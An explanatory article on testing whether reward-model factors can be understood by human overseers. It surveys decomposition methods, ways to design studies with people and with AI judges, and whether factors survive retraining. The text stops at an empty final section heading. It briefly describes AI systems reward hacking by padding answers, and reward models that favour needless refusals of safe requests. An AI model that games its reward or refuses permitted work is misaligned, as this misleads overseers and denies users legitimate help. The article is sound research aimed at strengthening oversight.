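# How to test whether the factors of a reward model are understandable to human overseers

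## What reward factors are and how they are obtained

A reward model is trained on human choices between answers. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns one number, which developers use to train an AI system, such as a chatbot, to produce high-scoring answers more often. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because the reward model is used in place of human judgement during training, its mistakes affect what the system learns.

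Several recent methods split the reward into parts, called reward factors, which their developers present as interpretable. This implies that an overseer can understand what each factor stands for. An overseer here is a person who uses the factors to judge, correct or approve a reward model or the system trained on it. How to test the claim depends on how the factors were obtained, because a factor that somebody named in advance can go wrong in different ways from one that a language model labelled after training.

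### One score per answer

Most reward models begin as language models. Developers replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear head, which is a list of weights, one for each number in the model's internal summary of the prompt and answer. The score is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its weight. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) writes the score as $r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\phi$ the internal summary and $w$ the list of weights.

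The training data are pairs. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. To learn from such choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things by paired comparison. It turns two scores into the probability that a person picks the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

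Suppose the first answer scores 2.0 and the second 0.5. From the difference of 1.5, the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a person prefers the first. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer the person chose, which is 0.20 if they chose the first and 1.70 if they chose the second. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over many thousands of pairs. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82, and a score of 2.0 on its own is neither good nor bad.

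Even from the difference between scores, an overseer can learn little about the reasons for it. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give the example of an answer that owes 40% of its score to helpfulness and 60% to length. An overseer who sees only the total cannot tell this answer from one that earned the same score by helpfulness alone, and a system in training can raise its reward by padding its answers. Raising the reward without improving quality is called reward hacking. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, and found a correlation of 0.488 between an answer's length and its score. They found this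 correlation because they suspected length and measured it, as the scores alone gave no sign of it.

Decompositions are meant to hint at what a reward is based on. Most of them replace the single number with a sum of products, one for each factor. Each product multiplies the factor score, which is how strongly the factor is present in a given answer, by the factor weight, which is how much the factor counts towards the total reward. A factor also needs a description in words to be useful to an overseer.

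### Named heads: ArmoRM

ArmoRM, the Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model, gets its factors from ratings that already existed under fixed headings. Wang and colleagues built it because pairwise choices throw information away. If raters give one pair of answers 1 and 5, and another pair 2 and 3, both pairs end up with the same label: second answer better. So they trained on the ratings themselves. Every heading has its own multi-objective reward head, an output that predicts the rating for one named quality, and training minimises the squared error

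$$\lVert W^\top \phi(x,y) - s \rVert^2$$

where $s$ is the list of ratings for the answer and $W$ holds one column of weights per head. No answer in the data carries all the ratings, so the error counts only the headings for which an answer has one. The language model underneath, a Llama-3 8B model that had already served as a Bradley-Terry reward model, stays frozen.

The 19 heads come from eight datasets. HelpSteer supplies five (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), UltraFeedback five (overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness), and a dataset of answers about code another five (complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability). BeaverTails supplies a yes-or-no judgement of safety, and three more datasets supply one overall score each. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the two helpfulness heads separate.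 About 200 annotators based in the United States rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback under a different rubric, so an overseer who sees a helpfulness score would need to know which head produced it.

Getting from 19 numbers to one takes a correction and a weighting. The correction deals with length. Most of the heads correlate strongly with the verbosity head, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of it from each:

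$$r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They choose $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected head has zero rank correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback data. The weighting is the job of a gating network, a small network that reads the prompt, but not the answer, and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y)$$

The gating network is trained on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, while everything else stays frozen. It is meant to give safety a large weight on a prompt likely to draw a dangerous answer and almost none on a maths problem. Because the factor weights change from prompt to prompt, an overseer cannot learn one fixed set of them.

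After the correction, a factor's name no longer exactly describes the number that enters the total. For example, "truthfulness" describes $r_k$, the score from the head trained on truthfulness ratings, but the total uses $r'_k$, which can be lower simply because an answer is long.

### Sparse autoencoder features: SARM and WIMHF

Ratings under 19 headings are expensive, and they limit the factors to qualities that somebody thought of in advance. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid them with a model called SARM, whose factors come from a sparse autoencoder: a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. If $h$ is the language model's internal state at some layer, the autoencoder computes

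$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

and learns by minimising $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$, the error in rebuilding the state from the features. TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. SARM has 16 times as many features as the state has numbers, and keeps 3/64 of the state's size active. For a state of 4,096 numbers that makes 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at a time.

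Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of web text, using a layer halfway up a Llama-3 model and only the state at the last token of each sentence. They reasoned that this state reflects the whole sentence where others reflect single words. No human preferences enter at this stage. They then cut away the layers above, froze the encoder, attached a linear head and trained the head and the lower layers on roughly 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The reward is

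$$r(x,y) = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

with $z_i$ as factor score and $w_i$ as factor weight. The weights can take either sign. A feature that GPT-4o described as calculations and programming has a weight of $+8.01 \times 10^{-4}$; one described as harmful actions and advice has $-8.77 \times 10^{-4}$. Those descriptions came last. Zhang and colleagues ran the finished reward model on a separate preference dataset, collected the passages that activated each feature and gave them to GPT-4o to summarise. Doing this after reward training matters, since the lower layers went on changing once the encoder was frozen and a feature may have shifted with them. Features that almost never activate get no description at all.

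WIMHF applies the same tool to a different object. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, set out to explain preference datasets, not to build a reward model for training. They turn each of the two answers in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one from the other, and fit a sparse autoencoder to the differences. It is tiny next to SARM's: 32 features, of which about four are active for a given pair. A separate regression then estimates how each feature bears on the choice:

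$$P(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell)$$

Here $y = 1$ means that the person chose the first answer, $z_j$ is the feature's value for the pair, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count, which Movva and colleagues include to separate a feature's effect from that of length. The coefficient $\beta_j$ corresponds to the factor weight. To get a description of each feature, they give GPT-5 five pairs with large values of the feature and have it describe how the two answers in a pair differ. In data from LMArena, a website where users vote between anonymous chatbots, refusing the user's request lowers an answer's predicted win rate by 31 points, while using headings, lists and bold type raises it by 19.

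WIMHF scores each factor on a pair of answers. The score is positive when the first answer has more of the feature and negative when the second does, so a single answer has no score. The coefficients measure only how a feature correlates with an answer being chosen, and something else about the answer may be the cause.

Luo and colleagues also work with differences, but without an autoencoder. They compute the differences between the internal summaries of chosen and rejected answers, then run principal component analysis on them. This standard method finds the directions along which data vary most, each at right angles to the others. There are as many directions as numbers in the summary, which is 2,048 for a small Gemma model. The method does not determine the sign of each direction, so a direction and its opposite are both candidate factors. They set a new user's factor weights from a few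 of that user's choices. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) move from individual users to whole populations in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a part specific to that user, and interpret the two separately.

### Topic models

Another decomposition borrows from topic modeling. A topic model describes documents as mixtures of word lists called topics. In a hypothetical newspaper archive, one topic might give high probability to "match", "striker" and "league", and another to "loan", "interest" and "bank". An article about a football club's debts would be a mixture of the two. The model receives only the count of each word in each document and infers topics that account for those counts.

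The version that matters here is Poisson factor analysis. Write $b$ for a document's word counts over a vocabulary of $V$ words, and suppose there are $K$ topics. Then

$$b \sim \text{Poisson}(\Phi\theta), \qquad \theta \sim \text{Gamma}(\alpha, 1)$$

Each column of the $V \times K$ table $\Phi$ is a topic, given as a probability for each word, and $\theta$ holds the strength of each topic in the document. The expected count of a word is the sum, over all topics, of the topic's strength times its probability for that word. Because none of these numbers is negative, topics cannot cancel one another out, which is the main reason people came to read topics as parts of a whole. The Gamma distribution on $\theta$ can favour values near zero, so that a document uses few topics.

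### The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model

Duan and colleagues carried this structure over to rewards, and with it the expectation that non-negative, sparse parts will be interpretable. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model, BNRM, computes

$$r(x,y) = \theta^\top \Phi = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k \Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\ \Phi_k \ge 0$$

with $K = 1{,}024$ factors. The factor scores $\theta$ vary from answer to answer. The factor weights $\Phi$ form a reward dictionary, a set of non-negative weights that BNRM learns from preference data and applies to all answers alike. Both should be sparse, for different reasons. Sparse $\theta$ means that few factors account for any one answer; sparse $\Phi$ means that some factors count for nothing anywhere.

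An invented example shows the purpose of the second kind of sparsity. The dictionary is $\Phi = (2, 1, 0)$, and the third factor tracks length. Answer A has factor scores $(0.9, 0, 0.1)$, and answer B, which is much longer, has $(0.2, 0.5, 3.0)$. Their rewards are 1.8 and 0.9, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 71% chance of being preferred. B's length gives it a high third factor score but adds nothing to its reward, because the third entry of $\Phi$ is zero.

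The model is Bayesian because it treats $\theta$ and $\Phi$ as uncertain quantities, each with a distribution. For every factor, the language model outputs the shape $\kappa$ and scale $\lambda$ of a Weibull distribution, which covers only positive numbers and is easy to sample. One draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets $\theta = \lambda(-\log(1-u))^{1/\kappa}$. The dictionary is modelled the same way, with its own parameters. Training maximises the fit to human choices minus a penalty, which is $\eta$ times the distance between these distributions and a Gamma(1,1) prior, whose density is highest at zero. Duan and colleagues set $\eta$ to $10^{-5}$, which makes the penalty very weak. Some of the sparsity comes instead from passing the scale through a function that turns negative values into zeros, which switches factors off completely.

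A topic is a column of word probabilities, so anyone can print its top ten words to see what it is about. In BNRM, the dictionary has only one number per factor. Factor 491, for example, has a weight of 0.0289, and nothing else in the model spells out what the factor is. Overseers have to infer its meaning from the answers that score high on it. Duan and colleagues took the 20 factors with the largest weights and gave GPT-5 each factor's weight and high-scoring answers. They asked it for a short name, an explanation and a verdict on whether the factor marks good behaviour, bad behaviour or a mixture. GPT-5 described factor 491 as step-by-step instructional writing.

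Factor 343 has a weight of 0.0302 and the label "Safety Misfire / Low-Quality Reply". Its top example is a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. In BNRM, neither a factor's score nor its weight can be negative, so a higher score on factor 343 raises the reward if all else stays the same. An overseer who saw the label and example would naturally mistake the factor for a penalty.

### Mixtures of reward experts

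The decompositions so far split an answer's merits, but expert mixtures began as a way to handle disagreement between people. Suppose half the annotators prefer answer A with probability 0.9 and the other half prefer B with probability 0.9. The best a single reward model can do is predict 0.5, which matches neither group. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when preferences come from a mixture of groups, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that a more expressive network cannot remove. The lower bound on this error rises as the groups' average preferences move apart.

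Their remedy is to train several reward heads, the experts, together with a router that reads the prompt and divides a weight of 1 among them:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\; \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

ArmoRM's gating network has much the same function as the router here, but ArmoRM's heads have names from the start because they are trained on ratings of named attributes. The experts here are trained only on choices between answers, with no labels for what each should specialise in. Shen and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushes the router towards equal weights, to keep one expert from dominating.

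Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, kept this architecture but trained the router to concentrate each prompt on few experts while using all the experts across a batch of prompts. Their training objective also penalises correlation between the experts' comparisons of pairs of answers. The final reward is the weighted average $\sum_k \pi_k(x)\, r_k(x,y)$. In one model with five experts, trained on Reddit questions, the router gave one expert a weight of 0.989 for a condo owner's question about a legal threat from the homeowners' association. It split a question about resting crushed garlic between two experts, 0.877 to 0.123. Wang and colleagues then labelled each expert by the most common subject among the 50 prompts for which the router gave it the most weight, with labels such as "cooking" and "fiction".

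In a mixture, the factor score is the routing weight, which is how strongly the router sends a prompt to an expert. The router sets this weight from the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cannot show which one the expert scores higher. From the label "cooking", an overseer can learn when the expert is weighted heavily, but not whether it scores short recipes above long ones.

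The same group took up this gap two months later. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, choose their examples by what they call contribution contrast, the routing weight times the size of the gap between the expert's scores for the two answers:

$$c_k = \pi_k(x)\,\big|\,r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\,\big|$$

In a hypothetical example, an expert that gets 0.8 of the routing and scores the two answers 0.1 apart contributes 0.08, while one that gets 0.2 and scores them 2.0 apart contributes 0.40, so the less-used expert affects the outcome more. For each of 20 experts, a language model is given the ten pairs with the largest contrast, along with which answer the expert supported, and summarises the pattern. The description can cover a subject, a preference or both.

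### Descriptions fixed before training and written afterwards

| Method | Number of factors | Factor score | Factor weight | Source of the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 19 | predicted rating | set for each prompt, never negative | headings of the rating datasets |
| SARM | 16 times the size of the internal state | feature activation | fixed, either sign | GPT-4o, from passages that activate the feature |
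| WIMHF | 32 | difference between two answers | fixed, either sign | GPT-5, from five pairs |
| BNRM | 1,024 | non-negative activation | same for all answers, never negative | GPT-5, from high-scoring answers |
| Expert mixtures | 5 or 20 in the models above | routing weight | no separate weight | top-routed prompts, or ten pairs with the largest contrast |

The last column matters most for testing. ArmoRM's factors were named before they were trained. For honesty, somebody wrote a rubric, raters applied it, and a head learned to predict their ratings. Such a factor can fail because the head predicts the ratings badly on new answers, or because an overseer's understanding of "honesty" differs from the rubric's definition. Because the name was chosen first, testers have a standard for the head. They can detect both failures by asking people to rate new answers for honesty and comparing those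 ratings with the head's output.

The other methods find the factor first and then guess its description from a small sample, sometimes five pairs. High-scoring answers may share no pattern that a person would recognise, but a language model asked to summarise them will usually describe one anyway. A test of these factors therefore has to begin by showing people the examples without the description, to find out whether they see any pattern. If they do, the test can then check whether the description fits answers that were not used to write it.

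## Stating who must understand the factors, and for what

Developers use "interpretable" for different properties of reward factors. Zhang and colleagues say SARM has "fine-grained interpretability" because its features are sparse and, they argue, each stands for one thing. *SAFER* (2025), which also applies sparse autoencoders to reward models, calls ArmoRM's named heads "interpretable components" but criticizes such methods for leaving the model's internal features opaque. Both statements can be true, because people may understand a head's name without knowing how the model computes its score.

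In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded that "interpretability" has no single meaning in machine learning. Two of the meanings he distinguished matter here. A model is decomposable when each part has an intuitive explanation, and simulatable when a person can work through every step from input to prediction in reasonable time. SARM's developers aim for decomposability. Nobody could simulate SARM, because a language model computes its features.

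Lipton also rejects the common view that linear models are interpretable simply because they are linear. Nobody can follow a linear model with enough inputs, and even a clearly named weight can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. The weight on a factor in a reward model likewise depends on which other factors the model includes.

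Lipton advises researchers to define interpretability before claiming that anything is interpretable. For explanations produced after training, he advises them to state an objective and show that the explanation meets it. According to *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), researchers "fail to ask what end the proposed interpretability serves". For reward factors, that end is oversight, so the definition has to say who the overseer is and what task they need to understand the factors for.

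### Five claims about one factor

Suppose a language model describes a reward factor as "declines unsafe requests". Someone who calls this factor interpretable could be making at least five claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it means for "declines unsafe requests" | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The factor's examples share something visible | High-scoring answers look alike to readers who have not seen the description | Readers do no better than chance at telling high-scoring answers from others |
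| The description fits the examples | High-scoring answers turn down unsafe requests and low-scoring ones do not | On new answers, people's judgements of whether the description applies are unrelated to the factor scores |
| The factor affects the reward as the description implies | Turning compliance into refusal raises the reward through this factor | The edit has no such effect, or an irrelevant edit has the same one |
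| A person can predict rewards from the factors | Someone who sees the factors can tell which of two new answers will score higher | People with the factors predict no better than people without them |
| A person with the factors catches faults they would otherwise miss | An overseer notices when the reward model favours a refusal that it should not | Overseers with the factors find no more planted faults than overseers without them |

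A factor can pass any one of these tests and fail another. For example, readers who haven't seen a factor's description might find a shared pattern in its ten highest-scoring answers, agreeing that all ten refuse a request. But if the description is "refuses harmful requests" and four of the ten requests were harmless, such as one for a limerick about a colleague, the description is wrong, because the factor tracks refusals in general.

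Now suppose all ten requests were unsafe, and people's judgements of new answers also match the factor scores. The description fits, but the score may still depend on something that usually accompanies a refusal, such as an apology. If so, adding "I'm sorry" to instructions for breaking into a house would raise the reward.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain this gap with a ladder of evidence from the theory of causation. Associations are on the lowest rung, the effects of interventions are on the next, and what would have happened in a particular case is at the top. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. In their example, which also concerns refusal, activity in a layer of a language model can predict whether the model will refuse without causing the refusal. Likewise, a description that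 predicts when a feature activates does not show what the feature causes. They add that automatic scores for such descriptions can be high even on random structure.

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, by Wang and colleagues, audits mixture experts for coherence, correspondence and composability, and reports a real case close to the invented one. One expert's description was that the user requests help with illegal, harmful or sexually explicit activities. A language model judged whether this description applied to 200 test examples, and its judgements had a correlation of 0.62 with the routing weights, the highest among the six example experts. But on the prompts routed to it most strongly, this expert was only 3.35 points more accurate than the average expert. An expert for competition mathematics had a correlation of 0.42 and an advantage of 32 points. The expert whose description best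 matched its routing therefore had the smallest accuracy advantage of the six in its supposed speciality, although accuracy is not the same as effect on the reward.

Knowing how much each part adds to a summed score does not settle how much causal effect it has either. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) measured how much each of 64 internal components of ArmoRM and of Skywork, a reward model with a single score, adds to the final score. Nadaf then swapped in each component's activity from the rejected answer and measured how far the score moved. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.03 for ArmoRM and −0.26 for Skywork, so a large contribution did not indicate a large causal effect. These results are little more than a reason for caution, because the components were layers of the network rather than reward factors and each correlation comes from a single pair of answers.

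Even a factor that does exactly what its description implies may not help anyone predict rewards, because other factors change at the same time. In the invented example, rewriting a dangerous answer as a refusal raises the score of "declines unsafe requests" by 2.0, which adds 0.8 to the reward at a weight of 0.4. The rewrite also removes the detailed instructions, which lowers the score of a second factor, "gives specific detail", by 1.5 and subtracts 0.9 from the reward at a weight of 0.6. The reward falls by 0.1, but an overseer who looked only at the first factor would have predicted a rise.

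*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence that being able to predict a model's output doesn't guarantee being able to find its faults. In four experiments, 3,800 participants guessed what a statistical model would predict for an apartment's price, then gave their own estimate of the price. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Only the number of features the model used (two or eight) and whether participants saw its coefficients varied. Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best.

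Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predicted price was much too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who could not. The gap almost disappeared in a later experiment when people read a note about the odd layout, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted them from the apartment itself.

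An overseer could make the same kind of mistake with the invented factor. For example, a user might ask which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, which is a safe question to answer. One answer explains, and the other refuses. The overseer sees that the refusal scores high on "declines unsafe requests", correctly predicts that the reward model will prefer it, and approves, even though the refusal is the worse answer.

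The five claims differ in how much an overseer gains from them, and a stronger claim can be true even when a weaker one is false. For example, an unusual factor score might prompt an overseer to look again and catch a fault, even though the factor's description is wrong.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of interpretability by who takes part and what they do. In an application-grounded test, the intended users do all or part of their real job, and the experimenter measures how well they do it. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with and without an explanation. In a human-grounded test, people who need no special training do a simplified version of the real task. A functionally-grounded test involves no people and uses a formal proxy for interpretability, such as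 how sparse a model is.

The claim that overseers can catch faults needs an application-grounded test, in which they review a reward model much as they would before its release. Simplified tasks suit most of the other claims. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two such tasks. In forward simulation, which tests the prediction claim, people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the counterfactual version, people say what would have to change in the input to produce a different output. Testers can measure a factor's effect on the reward largely without people, by editing answers and recording the new scores, though someone still has to decide what the factor's description implies.

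Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded tests most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question. Duan and colleagues expect sparse, non-negative factors to be readable, but this needs support from such experiments. So does any claim that one reward dictionary is more interpretable than another because more of its entries are zero.

Researchers have since used these terms more loosely. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) call their framework "human-grounded" although it requires no user studies. They compare the features of image models with concepts that people had already annotated. In the original scheme this would be a functionally-grounded test, because nobody tries to understand a feature. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule is that "the claim of the research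 should match the type of the evaluation".

### Choices to make before the test

The overseer's job determines most of the test's design. Someone who approves a reward model before training needs to know its general patterns and may have days to learn them. Someone who investigates one suspicious score needs the reasons for that score, perhaps within minutes. Doshi-Velez and Kim list both scope and available time among the things likely to change what makes an explanation good.

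They also list expertise. A crowdworker can see that an answer is a refusal, but it may take a chemist to judge whether the request was unsafe. Similarly, a reader who doesn't know a topic's words can't say which of them belong together. Researchers are convenient participants but often unrepresentative. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers who already knew sparse autoencoders rated interpretations of 40 features, and their pass-or-fail decisions agreed on 92.5% of them. This is good evidence that specialists find the same interpretations plausible, but it doesn't show how a newcomer would judge them.

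Crowdworkers may also have a chatbot do the work. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 submissions they had made on the recruitment platform Prolific. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. A small study that happens to recruit two or three heavy users would therefore have a problem, even though the average is reassuring. About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers. Tests of reward factors mostly use these formats, which Prolific's detector does not check because it screens only open-ended questions.

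What testers show people must depend on the claim being tested. Testers hide a factor's description when they ask people about a shared pattern, and hide the factor scores when they check the description. To make predictions, overseers need the descriptions, the scores and the weights. More information does not always help, though. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst of any group at guessing the model's predictions. In another experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and those who then saw coefficients were better at correcting its mistakes than people shown coefficients in the earlier experiments. Overseers of a reward model might likewise judge the answers themselves before seeing any factor scores.

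Testing only the factors with the best automatic scores supports a claim about those factors and no others. Wang and colleagues drew five experts at random from each model for their human ratings, which gives a fair but rough picture of the average. *From Input to Output* used features with low, middling and high scores, which made it possible to check whether people's ratings rose with the automatic ones. Neither method reliably includes a rare factor that matters. If "declines unsafe requests" were one of 1,024 factors, a random sample of 40 would include it about 4% of the time, so a tester who wants to make a claim about safety should include it deliberately. Testers should choose the answers shown for each factor with the same care, because the ten highest-scoring answers may all be clear refusals while the middling ones, which are far more common, show no clear pattern.

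The last thing to state is the pass mark. *From Input to Output* counts a feature as passed if its plausibility rating is at least 4. A threshold like this is easy to apply, but a comparison is more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overseers predict the winning answer in 76% of pairs when they have the factors, and in 74% without them, by picking the better answer. The factors have then added only 2 percentage points, even though 76% is well above the 50% expected from guessing. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend explanations written by people as another baseline. If overseers reached 85% with those, there would be room to improve the descriptions of the factors.

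The tester should also decide in advance the smallest difference worth detecting and recruit enough people to detect it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published their hypotheses beforehand and chose a sample size for their first experiment that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000.

### Whether AI judges can replace people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, and language models may now read factors better than people do. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators and GPT-5-mini predicted when features of a language model would activate, and their answers matched 97.3% of the time. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) designs statistical models for AI readers. It scores each one by whether a language model that sees only its printed form can answer questions about its predictions. Giving the best of these models to AI data analysts raised the analysts'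 scores on a benchmark by between 8% and 73%. If AI systems will be the ones reading the factors, it makes sense to test with AI readers.

An AI judge's success shows that similar AI readers can extract the information, but not that people can. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their tests measure interpretability for humans. Some models in their study also scored well only because the models' printed form contained the answers to the test questions.

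Agreement between AI judges and people also varies with the quality being rated. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), both rated the same 300 samples of chatbot behaviour, and their ratings correlated at 0.60 for guardedness and 0.14 for deference. A tester therefore cannot assume that close agreement on one factor will hold for another.

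Language models and people can disagree widely. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and a panel of three psychologists separately reviewed 723 candidate features. The language model accepted 286 and the psychologists accepted 138. Both accepted 103, so the psychologists rejected 183 features that the language model accepted. The language model may have been too lenient, or it may have detected real patterns that the psychologists missed. Either way, those features are of no more use to an overseer, because a pattern that only the language model can detect does not help a person judge the reward model.

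An AI system can also guide an overseer through the factors. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models explain themselves in conversation, adapting to what the person already understands, though it says direct inspection may suit safety-critical uses better. An overseer could ask the guide about the factor "declines unsafe requests" and then take the same prediction and fault-finding tests as anyone else. The comparison group would need the guide too, but without the factors, because otherwise any improvement might come from the guide alone.

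## Checking that retraining gives the same factors

Each of the five claims is about a particular factor, so testing a claim is of little use if the factor disappears when developers retrain the model. They retrain reward models whenever they collect new preferences or switch to a better language model. If overseers have learned that factor 343 means refusals, and the next run has no such factor, they have to learn the factors again and testers have to repeat their experiments. Retraining takes computing time but no participants, so testers should do it before they recruit anyone.

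A factor that appears in only one run can still be useful. In BNRM and SARM, the factors are part of the reward model, so a factor's description may be true of the one model that developers use, and someone auditing only that model could rely on it. WIMHF's features instead describe human choices, which don't change with the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values. A feature that appears with only some seeds therefore reflects the training run as well as the choices.

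### Why preferences alone do not fix the factors

Take BNRM's formula with two factors and an invented dictionary, $\Phi = (1, 1)$. Answer A has factor scores $(3, 0)$ and answer B has $(0, 2)$. Their rewards are 3 and 2, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers A. Now remix the scores of every answer with the same table of numbers:

$$\theta' = M\theta, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

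A's scores become $(1.5, 1.5)$ and B's become $(0.5, 1.5)$. The rewards are still 3 and 2. Each column of $M$ sums to 1, so the remix moves score between the factors without changing their total. The same holds for every other answer, so no amount of preference data could distinguish the two versions.

The explanation of A's win does change. Before the remix, A has only factor 1 and B has only factor 2, so the answers seem to have different merits. After the remix, both answers have the same amount of factor 2, and A wins because it has more of factor 1.

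The general rule is that any invertible table $A$ gives another version with the same rewards, as long as the weights change to compensate:

$$(A\theta)^\top (A^{-1})^\top \Phi = \theta^\top \Phi$$

BNRM requires its numbers to be non-negative, which excludes many of these versions but not the remix above, where all scores stay non-negative and $\Phi$ does not change.

Only the prior and the architecture can then determine which version training produces. BNRM's Gamma(1,1) prior has density $e^{-\theta}$ for each factor, so its density for an answer depends only on the sum of the answer's factor scores. Those sums are 3 and 2 in both versions, so the prior density is the same. A Gamma prior with a shape below 1 would favour the original version, because its density grows without limit as a score approaches zero. BNRM's training penalty compares whole distributions rather than single values,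 so it may not be exactly equal for the two versions, but it is too weak to have much influence.

The architecture probably does more to limit remixes of the factors. BNRM gets the scale of each factor score by cutting off a function at zero, and a mixture of two such functions is usually not another function of the same kind. This makes some remixes harder to reach, although the underlying language model can partly compensate by adapting during training. Which of the remaining remixes a run reaches depends on its random starting values, which differ from run to run.

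Other decompositions constrain their factors more. Each head in ArmoRM learns to predict its own ratings, so replacing honesty with a blend of honesty and verbosity would raise the error. ArmoRM's factor weights are less constrained, because the gating network learns them from preference pairs alone. If two heads give nearly the same scores, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the reward. Principal component analysis gives the same directions, apart from their signs, every time it runs on the same data, unless two directions have equal variance.

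### BNRM's uniqueness argument

Duan and colleagues nevertheless state that BNRM's decomposition is unique up to permutation and scaling. If so, two runs could differ only in the order of the factors and the units of their scores. They treat the reward formula as a case of non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes a table of non-negative numbers as the product of two other non-negative tables. They borrow a condition called the selective window from Gillis and Rajkó's *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022).

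As Duan and colleagues write it, the condition holds for factor $k$ if some row of $\Phi$ has a positive entry for that factor and zeros for all the others. This makes sense for a topic model, where $\Phi$ has one row per word. If "striker" occurs only in the football topic, its row meets the condition for that topic. With thousands of words, every topic could have a word that occurs in no other.

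BNRM's $\Phi$ is a single list of 1,024 weights, so a table of it with one column per factor has only one row. That row meets the condition for factor $k$ only if the other 1,023 weights are zero, which would leave the reward model with a single working factor. The condition fails in the model that Duan and colleagues analyse, because at least three factors have positive weights.

Their other condition is sparsity. Gillis and Rajkó describe a more specific pattern, the zero-region window, in which some row has a zero for a given factor and positive entries for all the others. Sparsity does not guarantee this pattern. If the table has only one row, a factor can meet the condition only if its weight is zero.

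The argument still fails if we apply the selective window to the factor scores and require answers in which only one factor is active. The invented example has such answers, since A uses only factor 1 and B uses only factor 2, and its scores are also sparse and non-negative. Yet the remix, which is neither a reordering nor a rescaling, leaves every reward unchanged.

The difference arises because each document constrains a topic model more than each answer constrains BNRM's factors. A topic model with a vocabulary of 5,000 words has to fit 5,000 word counts per document. BNRM's factors only have to produce one number per answer, and the training data record only which of two answers a person preferred.

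### BNRM's evidence from repeated runs

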